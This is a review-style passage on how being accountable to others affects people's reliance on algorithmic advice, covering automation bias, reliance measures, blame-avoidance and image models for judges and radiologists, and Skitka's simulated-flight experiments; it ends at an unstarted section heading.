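# Social accountability and how much people rely on algorithmic recommendations

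## What accountability and reliance on algorithms mean

Hospitals, courts, banks and airlines give their staff software that recommends what to decide. The staff usually make the final decision, and they usually have to answer for it to someone, such as a supervisor, a patient, a higher court or voters. Researchers who study social accountability and algorithmic advice ask whether people who expect to answer for a decision follow the software more or less closely, and whether they get better at noticing when it is wrong.

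For example, a radiologist may be reading a mammogram that software has rated as harmless. She thinks she sees a faint cluster of white specks in one corner, but she isn't sure. Whether she recalls the woman for more tests or sends her home, her own name goes on the report. If cancer is found a year later, the patient may want to know why, the head of department may review the file, and a court could read it. If she recalls many healthy women, her colleagues will notice that too.

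Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the algorithm's advice. The radiologist relies on it if she sends the woman home. Recalling the woman would be an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation. The two choices also look different to whoever judges the radiologist later. Following the software may give her cover, or protection from blame, because the software flagged nothing either. But it may also make her look like someone who lets a machine do her job. Researchers call this second worry image concern, which covers anything that following or rejecting the advice might tell others about oneself.

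### Accountability and its neighbours

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to others and be rewarded or punished for it. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research in organisations, describes an accountable person as someone who expects an evaluation, believes she might have to explain herself, believes that this has consequences, and has an audience in mind. Accountability therefore depends on what the decision-maker believes, and the evaluation need never happen. A hospital can audit every scan without creating accountability in a radiologist who has never heard of the audit, while a rumour of an audit that never happens may make her feel very accountable. Telling participants in an experiment that they are accountable therefore doesn't show that they feel accountable.

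Three other things are often treated as accountability. One is feeling responsible. The radiologist may care a great deal about getting the reading right even when nobody is watching, and some researchers count this as a component of accountability, in which people are their own audience. Others, as Hall and colleagues report, reserve the word for cases with an external audience. Only the narrower use fits social accountability.

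Payment for accuracy also differs from accountability. A bonus for correct judgments gives people a reason to be careful, but nobody asks them to explain their decisions. Experiments sometimes confuse the two. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) points out that several experiments on accountability for results offered participants a cash bonus but no meeting with an evaluator. Money can change how much people rely on algorithms even without an audience. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, cites work by Greiner and colleagues in which performance pay and tournament prizes both increased reliance on algorithmic advice compared with fixed pay. If an experiment introduces a bonus and an audience together, either could explain the result.

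*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) describes a registered trial, now under way, in which participants forecast demand for products and can earn a bonus for accuracy. Separately from the bonus, the experimenters vary whether responsibility for the forecasting tool's errors falls on the participant or on an outside analytics team whose job is to monitor and correct the tool. A second experiment splits accountability into who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the tool's output. Each experiment is to have about 400 participants, and the trial is due to run until December 2027.

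Legal liability, the last of the three, is a rule about who pays or loses a licence when harm follows, and it applies whether or not the person thinks about it. Conversely, the radiologist can be accountable to her colleagues for a reading that would never reach a court. Liability also doesn't always match a person's real influence over the decision. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, a European paper, describes clinicians who remain formally responsible while relying more and more on the software's output in their reasoning, and suggests that worry about having a defensible record may make them defer to it more. There is little direct evidence from psychiatry, so this is a plausible mechanism more than a finding.

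### To whom, for what, and when

An audience is the person or body to whom the decision-maker must answer. For the radiologist, it might be a superior, her peers, the public or a court. Patil and colleagues distinguish sympathetic audiences, such as one's own team, from neutral experts and from hostile outsiders. They note that a few words can turn a friendly request for an explanation into a demand for a defence. Audiences also differ in what they can see, and following the advice can protect the decision-maker from blame only if the audience knows what the advice was. A patient may never learn that the hospital used software, whereas a court may get the full log.

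Process accountability means being judged on how you reached a decision, and outcome accountability means being judged on how it turned out. Under the first, the head of department asks whether the radiologist compared the image with earlier ones, and under the second, whether there was a cancer. Most real systems mix the two. According to Patil and colleagues, participants in experiments on process accountability have mostly not known what their evaluators consider a good procedure. Organisations tend to specify this, which makes it harder to apply laboratory results to hospitals. If the written procedure amounts to "consult the software and document any disagreement", a radiologist who answers for her process has a fairly strong reason to agree with the software.

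Whether accountability improves judgement depends partly on when people learn they will be held accountable. If the radiologist knows before she decides that a senior colleague will question her, she can look at the image again. If she finds out after the decision has gone out, she can only change her account of it, and people in that position tend to look for justifications. The effect also depends partly on whether the person already knows what the audience wants to hear.

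### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives an idea of how large over-reliance can get. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system some credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A tool in daily use might well produce different figures.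 Because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, it also cannot show how accountability would have affected the ratings.

Automation bias is a narrower idea. It means using an automated aid's output as a substitute for checking other available information, a definition that goes back to *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on simulated flight tasks and related studies, describes two kinds of error that come with it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. The radiologist commits one if the software leaves the cluster of specks unmarked and she never looks in that corner. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid despite contrary information. She commits one if the software flags an old scar as a tumour and she orders a biopsy, although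 last year's images show the same scar.

The phrase "other available information" limits what counts as automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, apply the term only when contrary evidence is within reach. If the software is wrong but nothing in the image reveals the error, a radiologist who follows it has over-relied in the sense above, but she has not shown automation bias, because she had nothing to check. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload.

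Researchers distinguish a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, a person never checks the contrary evidence, while in the strong form she knows about it and follows the machine anyway. Having to answer to an audience that will ask whether she checked is directly relevant to the weak form. The effect on the strong form is harder to predict, because she has already seen the evidence and trusted the software over it.

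Researchers study under-reliance as algorithm aversion, in which people discount or avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite ways that trust can fail to match what the system can do.

### Measuring reliance

When the decision is a number, the usual measure is weight on advice, which is also the main outcome in the trial by Dharanikota and Ilango. Participants give a first estimate, see the advice, and then give a final estimate:

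weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the radiologist measures a tumour at 20 mm, the software puts it at 30 mm, and she then revises her estimate to 26 mm. Her weight on advice is (26 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.6, which means she moved 60% of the way towards the software's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and can become very large when the two are very close, so researchers often cap it or drop extreme cases.

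The 0.6 does not measure whether the surgeon's estimate became more accurate when she moved it. If the tumour turns out to be 28 mm across when she removes it, her error has shrunk from 8 mm to 2 mm, but if it is 21 mm, her error has grown from 1 mm to 5 mm.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often count how often people agree with the advice, or how often they switch to it after first deciding otherwise. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and object that neither count shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Counting agreement also doesn't show whether the advice influenced the decision. If a radiologist and her software reach the same correct answer separately, she counts as having followed the advice, although it may not have influenced her. Some measures therefore use only the cases where the person's first decision differed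 from the advice.

The rate at which people follow recommendations can hide large differences in how well they decide. Suppose an algorithm gives 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and each decision has only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one. Someone who follows every recommendation gets 90 decisions right. Two other people each reject ten recommendations. The first picks the ten at random, rejecting on average nine right recommendations and one wrong one, and so gets about 82 decisions right. The second rejects the ten wrong recommendations and gets all 100 decisions right.

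| Behaviour | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects ten at random (average) | 9 | 9 | 82 |
| Rejects the ten wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both people who reject advice have a reliance of 90%, and both over-rely less than the person who follows everything. One of them makes eight more mistakes than that person and the other makes ten fewer. More generally, if *k* of the ten rejected recommendations are wrong, the number of correct decisions is 80 + 2*k*. The rejections pay off only when *k* is above five, and picking at random gives an average of one. So a person has to be a good deal better than chance at spotting errors before extra scepticism towards a fairly accurate algorithm helps at all. (This counts all errors equally. A missed cancer is usually worse than a needless recall, and a radiologist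 could sensibly accept several needless recalls to avoid one.)

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task, and separately measures what they lose by following recommendations at the wrong rate and what they lose by failing to tell situations apart.

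Appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, can rise even if people don't get better at telling the two apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that they had got better at telling right advice from wrong. They may simply have followed the advice a little more often, which raises the score as long as most of the advice is right.

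*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, summarises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as expecting the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias and to be able to disregard or reverse an output. Being able to override outputs improves decisions only if people do it in the right cases.

### Accountability in the 2026 reviews

Recent reviews largely agree on what automation bias is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Its cause is less settled. Jovchevski and colleagues set out two explanations, that people use the machine's output to save mental effort and that they trust the machine more than it deserves. An experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite gives some support to both. Its 2,784 participants were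 less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI.

The same reviews cover accountability only briefly. Bengio and colleagues write that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with task, interface and accountability, and they list greater human accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed for non-AI automation. Jovchevski and colleagues name the distribution of accountability as a factor, alongside workload and time pressure, but do not give the direction of its effect. Raees and Papangelis tabulate common interventions, including explanations, second opinions and interfaces that force people to think first, but accountability is not among them. This may be partly because 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who do not have to answer to a patient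 or head of department afterwards.

Irlenbusch's survey does not assume that accountability is a remedy, because it can lead experts to reject useful AI or to conform to it too strongly. As an example of rejection, Irlenbusch cites Allen and Choudhury, who found more algorithm aversion among experienced workers and attributed it to their feeling more accountable for what might happen if they accepted bad advice. Irlenbusch thinks this may be a rational response from people who are blamed for a system they do not fully control. Even if it is rational for the expert, the patient could still end up with a worse decision.

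## Theory: three ways that answering to others can change reliance

A radiologist who expects questions about her readings may look harder at the scan (effort), agree with the software to protect herself from blame (cover), or disagree with it to protect how others see her (image). Effort should help her catch the software's mistakes without making her reject its correct advice. Cover and image instead change how willing she is to go along with the software, whether or not it is right.

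### Effort

Most of the theory about effort predates today's AI and concerns judgements people make without software. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, assume that people avoid mental work when they can, so an accountable person looks for the easiest way to satisfy her audience. If she knows what the audience thinks and hasn't yet taken a position, she can adopt its view. If she doesn't know, she has to anticipate objections from several sides, which Tetlock and colleagues call preemptive self-criticism. If she has already taken a position, backing down would look weak, so she puts her effort into defending it.

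They tested this on 325 people, who gave opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. Some participants believed that their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to explain their opinions to another participant, and either knew nothing about that person's politics or knew that the person was consistently liberal or conservative. Some wrote down their private thoughts before giving an opinion, and others afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Thoughts that covered only one side of an issue scored 1, and thoughts that included two competing considerations without connecting them scored 3.

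| Audience | Complexity, thoughts written before the opinion | Complexity, thoughts written after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Answering to an unknown audience made people think in more complex ways, but only if they hadn't yet committed themselves to a position. If they had, it made their thinking simpler than that of people who answered to nobody. Both effects were fairly small and near the bottom of the scale. The experiment also can't show that anyone's judgement improved, because there is no correct opinion on the death penalty.

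People who knew their audience's politics shifted their opinions towards the audience's. On a second seven-point scale, where higher scores are more liberal, the average opinion was 4.80 without an audience, 5.49 with a liberal one and 4.37 with a conservative one. The shift happened only among people who had written down their thoughts first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to be more or less automatic. They suggest that these participants had tried to see the issues as the other person would. So a radiologist who knows that her boss trusts the software may find reasons to trust it herself, rather than just pretend to agree.

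The finding about commitment could also apply to studies of advice, since many of them ask participants for a first estimate before showing the algorithm's. An accountable participant who has already recorded an estimate might want to defend it, and might move less towards good advice for that reason alone.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thought when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. They should also expect the audience to care about accuracy, to be more interested in how they reached the decision than in whether it had a particular result, to know the subject reasonably well, and to have a legitimate reason for asking. Most of these conditions rule out a response that is easier than careful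 thought. A radiologist can't tailor her answer to a reviewer whose opinion she doesn't know, and she will struggle to bluff one who also reads mammograms. If she thinks the reviewer has no legitimate reason to ask, she may resent the question and do the minimum.

Few workplaces meet all of these conditions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people usually know the views of the managers or voters they answer to. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, found that accountability could lead them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Tetlock told Beck, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

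Thinking harder can also make judgment worse. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers list benefits of accountability, such as better-calibrated probabilities and more attention to evidence against one's own hypothesis. But they also cite experiments in which accountability made people more easily distracted by information of little diagnostic value. A radiologist who feels she must account for everything in a patient's file might reject correct advice because of an irrelevant detail.

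A penalty for uncaught errors gives a user reason to check an aid's output when the average penalty from following it blindly outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose an aid is wrong 6% of the time, a check always reveals an error, and the time and trouble of a check are as bad for the user as a penalty of 0.5. If the penalty for an uncaught error is 5, following the aid blindly brings an average penalty of 0.06 × 5 = 0.3, so she doesn't check. If the penalty rises to 10, the average is 0.6 and checking becomes worthwhile. The switch comes at a penalty of 0.5 / 0.06, or about 8.3. Her reliance then falls from all of the aid's outputs to the 94% that are correct, because she rejects only the wrong ones.

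The result depends on the assumptions. With a penalty of 10, she goes back to not checking if a check catches only 80% of errors, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. She also stops if she believes the aid errs only 4% of the time, or if she thinks half of uncaught errors will never be discovered. Stricter accountability can raise the penalty or the chance of discovery, but an uninformative check still won't reveal errors.

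More checking doesn't always benefit the organisation either. If an uncaught error does harm worth 5 but the penalty for it is 10, then 100 checks use resources worth 50 and prevent harm worth 30.

### Process and outcome accountability

A good deal of laboratory evidence supports Lerner and Tetlock's preference for an audience that asks about process. Patil and colleagues review studies in which people who had to justify their procedure searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. One explanation is that a person who answers for a result she can't fully control may become anxious and rigid, while a person who answers for her method knows that a defensible method will protect her. Another possible explanation is that outcome accountability gives people a reason to be accurate but no guidance on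 how.

The advantage depends on the task, though. Patil and colleagues cite work by de Langhe and colleagues in which outcome accountability hurt performance on simple tasks that called for step-by-step analysis but improved it on tasks that required judging a configuration as a whole. Reading a mammogram probably involves some of both.

Of the studies in the same review, a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen comes closest to algorithmic advice. The researchers gave participants an explicit rule for a task involving chance, and those offered a cash bonus for accuracy used the rule less. Patil and colleagues take this to suggest that outcome accountability can push people to look for something better than the established procedure. The result also closely resembles under-reliance on an algorithm. But because the bonus was the only stake, the experiment is better evidence about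 incentives than about accountability.

Process accountability can fail when people know exactly which procedure the audience wants. Patil and colleagues warn that they may then conform to that procedure to look rational, even if it is defective. Laboratory participants usually don't know what the audience wants, so they pick the most broadly defensible method they can think of, which tends to be a careful one.

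In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested a known procedure over ten months instead of the usual single session. They had 1,850 people forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All had the same training in forecasting methods. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to be scored on accuracy, on the quality of the forecasting process, or on both equally. Fellow forecasters supplied half of the process score by rating how useful each person's written reasons were and how well those reasons applied the training.

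Forecasters held accountable for outcomes were the most accurate. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with Brier scores, which add up the squared errors of probability forecasts and run from 0 (perfect) to 2. The average forecast scored 0.28 in the outcome group, 0.30 in the group with both kinds of accountability, and 0.33 in the process group. The gap between the outcome and process groups widened over time. Forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate in every group, so the methods themselves were not the problem. Chang and colleagues argue that holding people accountable for following a standard procedure discourages them from trying other strategies and learning from the results.

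Forecasters who answered to nobody did worst, at 0.41, but the researchers had recruited them separately and given them no training, so they make a poor control group. (Training made no detectable difference among forecasters who were accountable for outcomes.)

The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers revised their forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from this group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. But the revisions improved accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. People who answer for their process may therefore become better at convincing an audience without having better reasons.

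Forecasters in the outcome group had many chances to learn, because they received accuracy scores about three times a month. Users of an algorithm could likewise learn when to distrust it, but only if they find out fairly quickly which recommendations were wrong. A radiologist may wait years to hear about a missed cancer, and a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

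### Cover

That judge is the main example in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), which models what happens when departing from a recommendation has bad consequences for the person deciding. The judge must either detain the defendant, which is the safe choice, or release them, which is the risky one. A bad outcome means that the defendant would commit a crime or fail to appear in court if released. An algorithm recommends one of the two choices, but the judge also has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in the courtroom.

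There are two possible errors. Detaining someone who would have behaved well costs c_I, and releasing someone who then offends or disappears costs c_II. If p is the probability of a bad outcome, releasing has an expected cost of p × c_II and detaining has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. The judge should therefore release the defendant whenever p is no higher than

c_I / (c_I + c_II)

With c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, this threshold is 1/4, or 0.25.

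McLaughlin and Spiess then add a cost that the judge feels but that isn't part of the harm to society. She bears it only if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Let Δ_II be the extra cost of a release that goes badly after the algorithm recommended detention, and Δ_I the extra cost of a needless detention after it recommended release. Her thresholds for releasing become:

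after a "detain" recommendation: c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

after a "release" recommendation: (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

If Δ_II = 2, the threshold after "detain" falls to 1/6, or about 0.167. If Δ_I = 1, the threshold after "release" rises to 2/5, or 0.4.

The probability p here is the judge's estimate after she has already taken the recommendation into account. If a good algorithm recommends detention, her estimate ought to go up, and there is nothing wrong with that. Cover is the additional change in how high an estimate she will tolerate. Two cases show the damage it can do:

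| Recommendation | p | Cost to society of releasing / detaining | Cost as the judge feels it of releasing / detaining | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.80 | Detain |
| Release | 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 1.40 | Release |

In both cases the judge follows advice she would reject if she considered only the harm to society, and society is worse off by 0.2 on average.

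Cover has no effect when the judge is fairly sure about a case. With these numbers, it changes her decision only if her estimate lies between 0.167 and 0.25 after "detain", or between 0.25 and 0.4 after "release". As the extra penalties grow, these ranges widen, until she overrides the algorithm only when she is certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in their model cover can never reduce the expected harm to society, and that a recommendation can be worse than none. In the simplest case, the algorithm has no information that the judge lacks, but its recommendations still move her thresholds.

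The two extra penalties probably differ in size. If the judge releases someone against advice and that person commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake, but if she detains someone against advice, nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. McLaughlin and Spiess make the same point about doctors, who risk a lawsuit for skipping a recommended test but little more than an insurer's complaint for ordering an unnecessary one. So cover should increase people's willingness to follow cautious recommendations more than their willingness to follow bold ones.

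The extra costs could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion leads to the same behaviour as an audience if people treat the recommended option as their reference point. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, the extra costs are (λ − 1)c_I and (λ − 1)c_II. A judge with λ = 2 would act as if Δ_I were 1 and Δ_II were 3, even if nobody reviewed her decisions. Evidence that people stick too closely to recommendations therefore doesn't show that they want protection from blame. To test for that, researchers have to change the audience, or what it can see, and see whether the behaviour changes. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's work on bail decisions as evidence that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

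The model also assumes that, apart from the fear of blame, the judge weighs the two errors as society does. If she doesn't, the fear of blame can improve her decisions. Suppose she considers a needless detention and a bad release equally serious and gives both a weight of 1. Without the fear of blame, she would release anyone with a p of up to 0.5, which is far too lenient by society's threshold of 0.25. With Δ_II = 2, her threshold after a "detain" recommendation is 1 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.25, which happens to match society's.

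The penalty for an override might also apply regardless of how the decision turns out, for example if every override requires a long form. McLaughlin and Spiess note that people may then follow a recommendation they know is wrong. If a judge assigns a loss of 1 to a needless detention and a larger loss to filling out the form, she will follow a recommendation to detain a defendant she knows is harmless.

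Fear of blame could also make people rely less on recommendations. The experts in Irlenbusch's survey who reject useful AI seem to fear being blamed for trusting it. If an audience judged mistakes made by following the software more harshly than mistakes made by overriding it, following would carry the extra penalty, and the thresholds would move away from the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess assume this does not happen, so whether recommendations protect people from blame depends on how audiences assign it.

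### Changing what the algorithm recommends

McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the recommendations rather than the judge's incentives. If she is afraid to override a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise have recommended detention. This reduces the number of cases in which fear distorts her decision. They prove the result for small extra penalties, under some regularity conditions, and note exceptions.

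Their own example can give a sense of how much this achieves. The judge and the algorithm each see a separate score, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two scores add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends release when its own score is low enough. Take the error costs from before, with Δ_II = 2 and no extra cost for overriding "release". If the algorithm recommends release for a share m of defendants, the expected loss to society per defendant works out as

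0.375m² + 0.389(1 − m)²

Without fear of blame, both coefficients would be 0.375 and the best m would be 0.5. Fear of blame raises the best m to about 0.509, so the algorithm should recommend detention for 49.1% of defendants instead of 50%. This small change recovers very little of the loss. Even if the judge overrode "detain" only when she was certain, the best share of "detain" recommendations would still be about 43%.

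A neutral option, which McLaughlin and Spiess propose, helps more. The algorithm gives no recommendation in uncertain cases, so the judge has nothing to contradict. The table gives the expected loss per 1,000 defendants in the same example, counting each needless detention as 1.

| Advice the judge receives | No fear of blame | Fear of blame (Δ_II = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 375.0 | 375.0 |
| "Detain" or "release", half each | 187.5 | 191.0 |
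| "Detain" or "release", best split | 187.5 | 190.9 |
| "Detain", "release" or "don't know", best split | 125.0 | 126.5 |

The third option saves 64.4 for the fearful judge, but it would save 62.5 for a judge with no fear. Nearly all of the gain comes from three messages carrying more information than two. Fear could matter more in other settings, especially where most cases are close calls.

If a judge would otherwise see the algorithm's full risk score, withholding it only removes information, so information can't explain any benefit. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding some scores can still help. A score close to the threshold provides little information about which choice is better, but the judge may still read it as a recommendation and become more cautious. Hiding a narrow band of scores around the threshold can therefore remove more distortion than useful information.

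Both remedies assume that the audience's reaction is fixed. They assume that the extra penalty for overriding "detain" stays the same however rarely the algorithm recommends it, and that "don't know" brings no blame. In a real court, the public might take a rarer warning more seriously and think worse of a judge who releases a defendant in spite of it.

### Image

Cover from blame matters only if someone may later find out that the decision was wrong. Image concern can affect people even if nobody ever finds out, because others can see them follow the advice. Almog (2025) observes in *Barriers to AI Adoption* that AI recommendations leave a lasting record that others can audit, whereas it is hard to establish afterwards who suggested what in a meeting. For example, a hospital can count how often a radiologist changed her reading to match the software's.

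Her colleagues could take a high count as a sign that she isn't making much effort, that she lacks the skill to read the images herself, or that she has the skill but no confidence in her own judgement. But Almog notes that heavy reliance might also make her look adaptable and good with technology. Their impression presumably depends largely on what they think of the software. If everybody in the department knows that it reads images better than they do, a radiologist who keeps overruling it may look vain. Whether being observed raises or lowers reliance is therefore an empirical question. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Almog's experiments, in which online workers followed AI less when an evaluator could see them doing it.

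A simple condition describes when someone rejects advice that she believes. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that getting it right is worth b to her, and that she thinks the advice is right with probability q. Choosing the recommended answer over the other one raises her expected benefit by b(2q − 1). If following the advice costs her k in reputation, she rejects advice that she thinks is probably right when

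k > b(2q − 1) > 0

With b = 5 and k = 3, she follows the advice only if she is at least 80% sure it is right, compared with 50% without an audience. If she is 70% sure, following it has an expected benefit of 2 but harms her image by 3, so she gives an answer that she believes has only a 30% chance of being correct. If following the advice improved her image by 3 instead, she would follow it whenever she thought it had more than a 20% chance of being right.

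The cost k may be a lost contract or promotion, but it may also be embarrassment, which Almog treats as a separate motive. An employer who convincingly promises to reward only accuracy should be able to remove the career part of k, but the embarrassment might remain.

If the audience sees only how often she agrees with the software overall, she could appear independent without losing much accuracy by rejecting its advice only where she thinks the two answers are about equally likely to be right. This works only if she can tell which cases those are.

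### What each account predicts for right and wrong advice

Tetlock and Mellers give an example that helps compare these accounts. Equally skilled analysts must decide whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons. Those who are terrified of missing a weapons programme will raise many false alarms, while those who are terrified of false alarms will miss more programmes. Accountability can push analysts in either direction, but unless it improves their information or how they process it, it can only change the mix of errors.

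Effort is the only one of the three that can make people better at telling right advice from wrong. It should reduce how often they follow wrong advice, as long as they can find evidence that could expose the error, and leave their use of right advice roughly unchanged. Cover should make people follow both right and wrong advice more often. Image concern should make them follow both less often if reliance looks bad, and more often if it looks good.

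Some invented numbers show what researchers might see, again with 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and two possible answers to each question.

| Situation | Right advice followed (of 90) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audience | 80 | 7 | 83 |
| Effort | 80 | 3 | 87 |
| Cover | 86 | 9 | 87 |
| Image, reliance looks bad | 70 | 5 | 75 |

Effort and cover lead to the same number of correct decisions here, although cover makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. Cover helps because this person was rejecting too much good advice to begin with. A study that reports only accuracy couldn't distinguish effort from cover. A study that reports only how often people followed the advice could miss the effects of cover and image, because they can cancel out in the average.

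Cover, a favourable image and conformity to a boss known for trusting the software all produce the same pattern in such a table. Researchers can separate them by varying what the audience knows. If the audience will learn only whether the final decision was correct, not what the algorithm recommended, the effects of cover and image should disappear while the effect of effort remains. If it will learn the recommendation and the decision but not the outcome, people have little reason to seek cover against a bad result, but they may still worry about their image. The kind of advice matters too. People seeking cover should follow mainly cautious recommendations, such as "detain" or "order the test", whereas someone who worries about looking dependent on a machine has a reason to reject both bold and cautious advice.

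## Early experiments: making operators accountable for work with automated aids

Extra effort helps people catch an automated aid's mistakes only if they have something reliable to check it against. In the 1990s, psychologist Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago, Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and their colleagues ran experiments in which participants flew a simple simulated aircraft with an automated monitor that was sometimes wrong and instruments that were always right. *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994), a one-page conference paper, was among the first to bring accountability into this kind of task.

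### The simulated flight

Skitka's report for NASA describes the task, which ran on a personal computer with the screen divided into four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting circular target lined up with the symbol for her own aircraft. This tracking never stopped and demanded the steadiest attention. In another, a pink square moved across a map. Each time it reached a waypoint, marked by a red or blue triangle, the student pressed the button for that colour, as if radioing in her position. A third part showed gauges. If one entered its red zone, she had ten seconds to press the matching button, and if three did so at once, she pressed a reset button instead. The remaining corner showed messages from the monitoring aid, which announced each event and told her how to respond.

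A session consisted of eight flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds, with 100 events, about one every 40 seconds. The aid failed to announce six events and, for another six, gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Skitka describes it as 94% reliable at noticing events and 94% reliable at giving directions, so it was right on 88 of the 100 events. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate, so the students could have caught any of its mistakes by glancing at the right part of the screen.

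Eighty students took part, half of them with the aid and half without. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without it. (Skitka later gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

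They still performed better overall with the aid, giving more correct responses on average. The middle row is the difference between the other two.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 that the aid got wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid look nearly perfect on the twelve events partly because Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events as noticing them, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

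A student who always followed the aid's recommendations would have scored 88, almost exactly what the aided group scored. So accountability had plenty of room to improve performance, and the screen already showed all the information students needed to do better.

The students' low opinion of the aid did not make them check it. On average, they thought that it announced only 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct. Both estimates were too low, yet the students still followed most of its wrong instructions. In the penalty model of checking, someone who thinks an aid errs often should check it more, but only if she loses something when she misses an error. These students took part for course credit and had little to lose from a mistake.

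They may also have felt that the mistakes weren't really theirs. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023), a paper on hiring with AI, describes this as diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share with co-workers or an automatic system. The correlations come from only 39 students, who answered the questions after the flights, so some may have blamed the aid because they had done badly. Still, if people check less because they feel the machine has taken over responsibility, telling them they will have to answer for the result is an obvious thing to try.

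### Answering for accuracy

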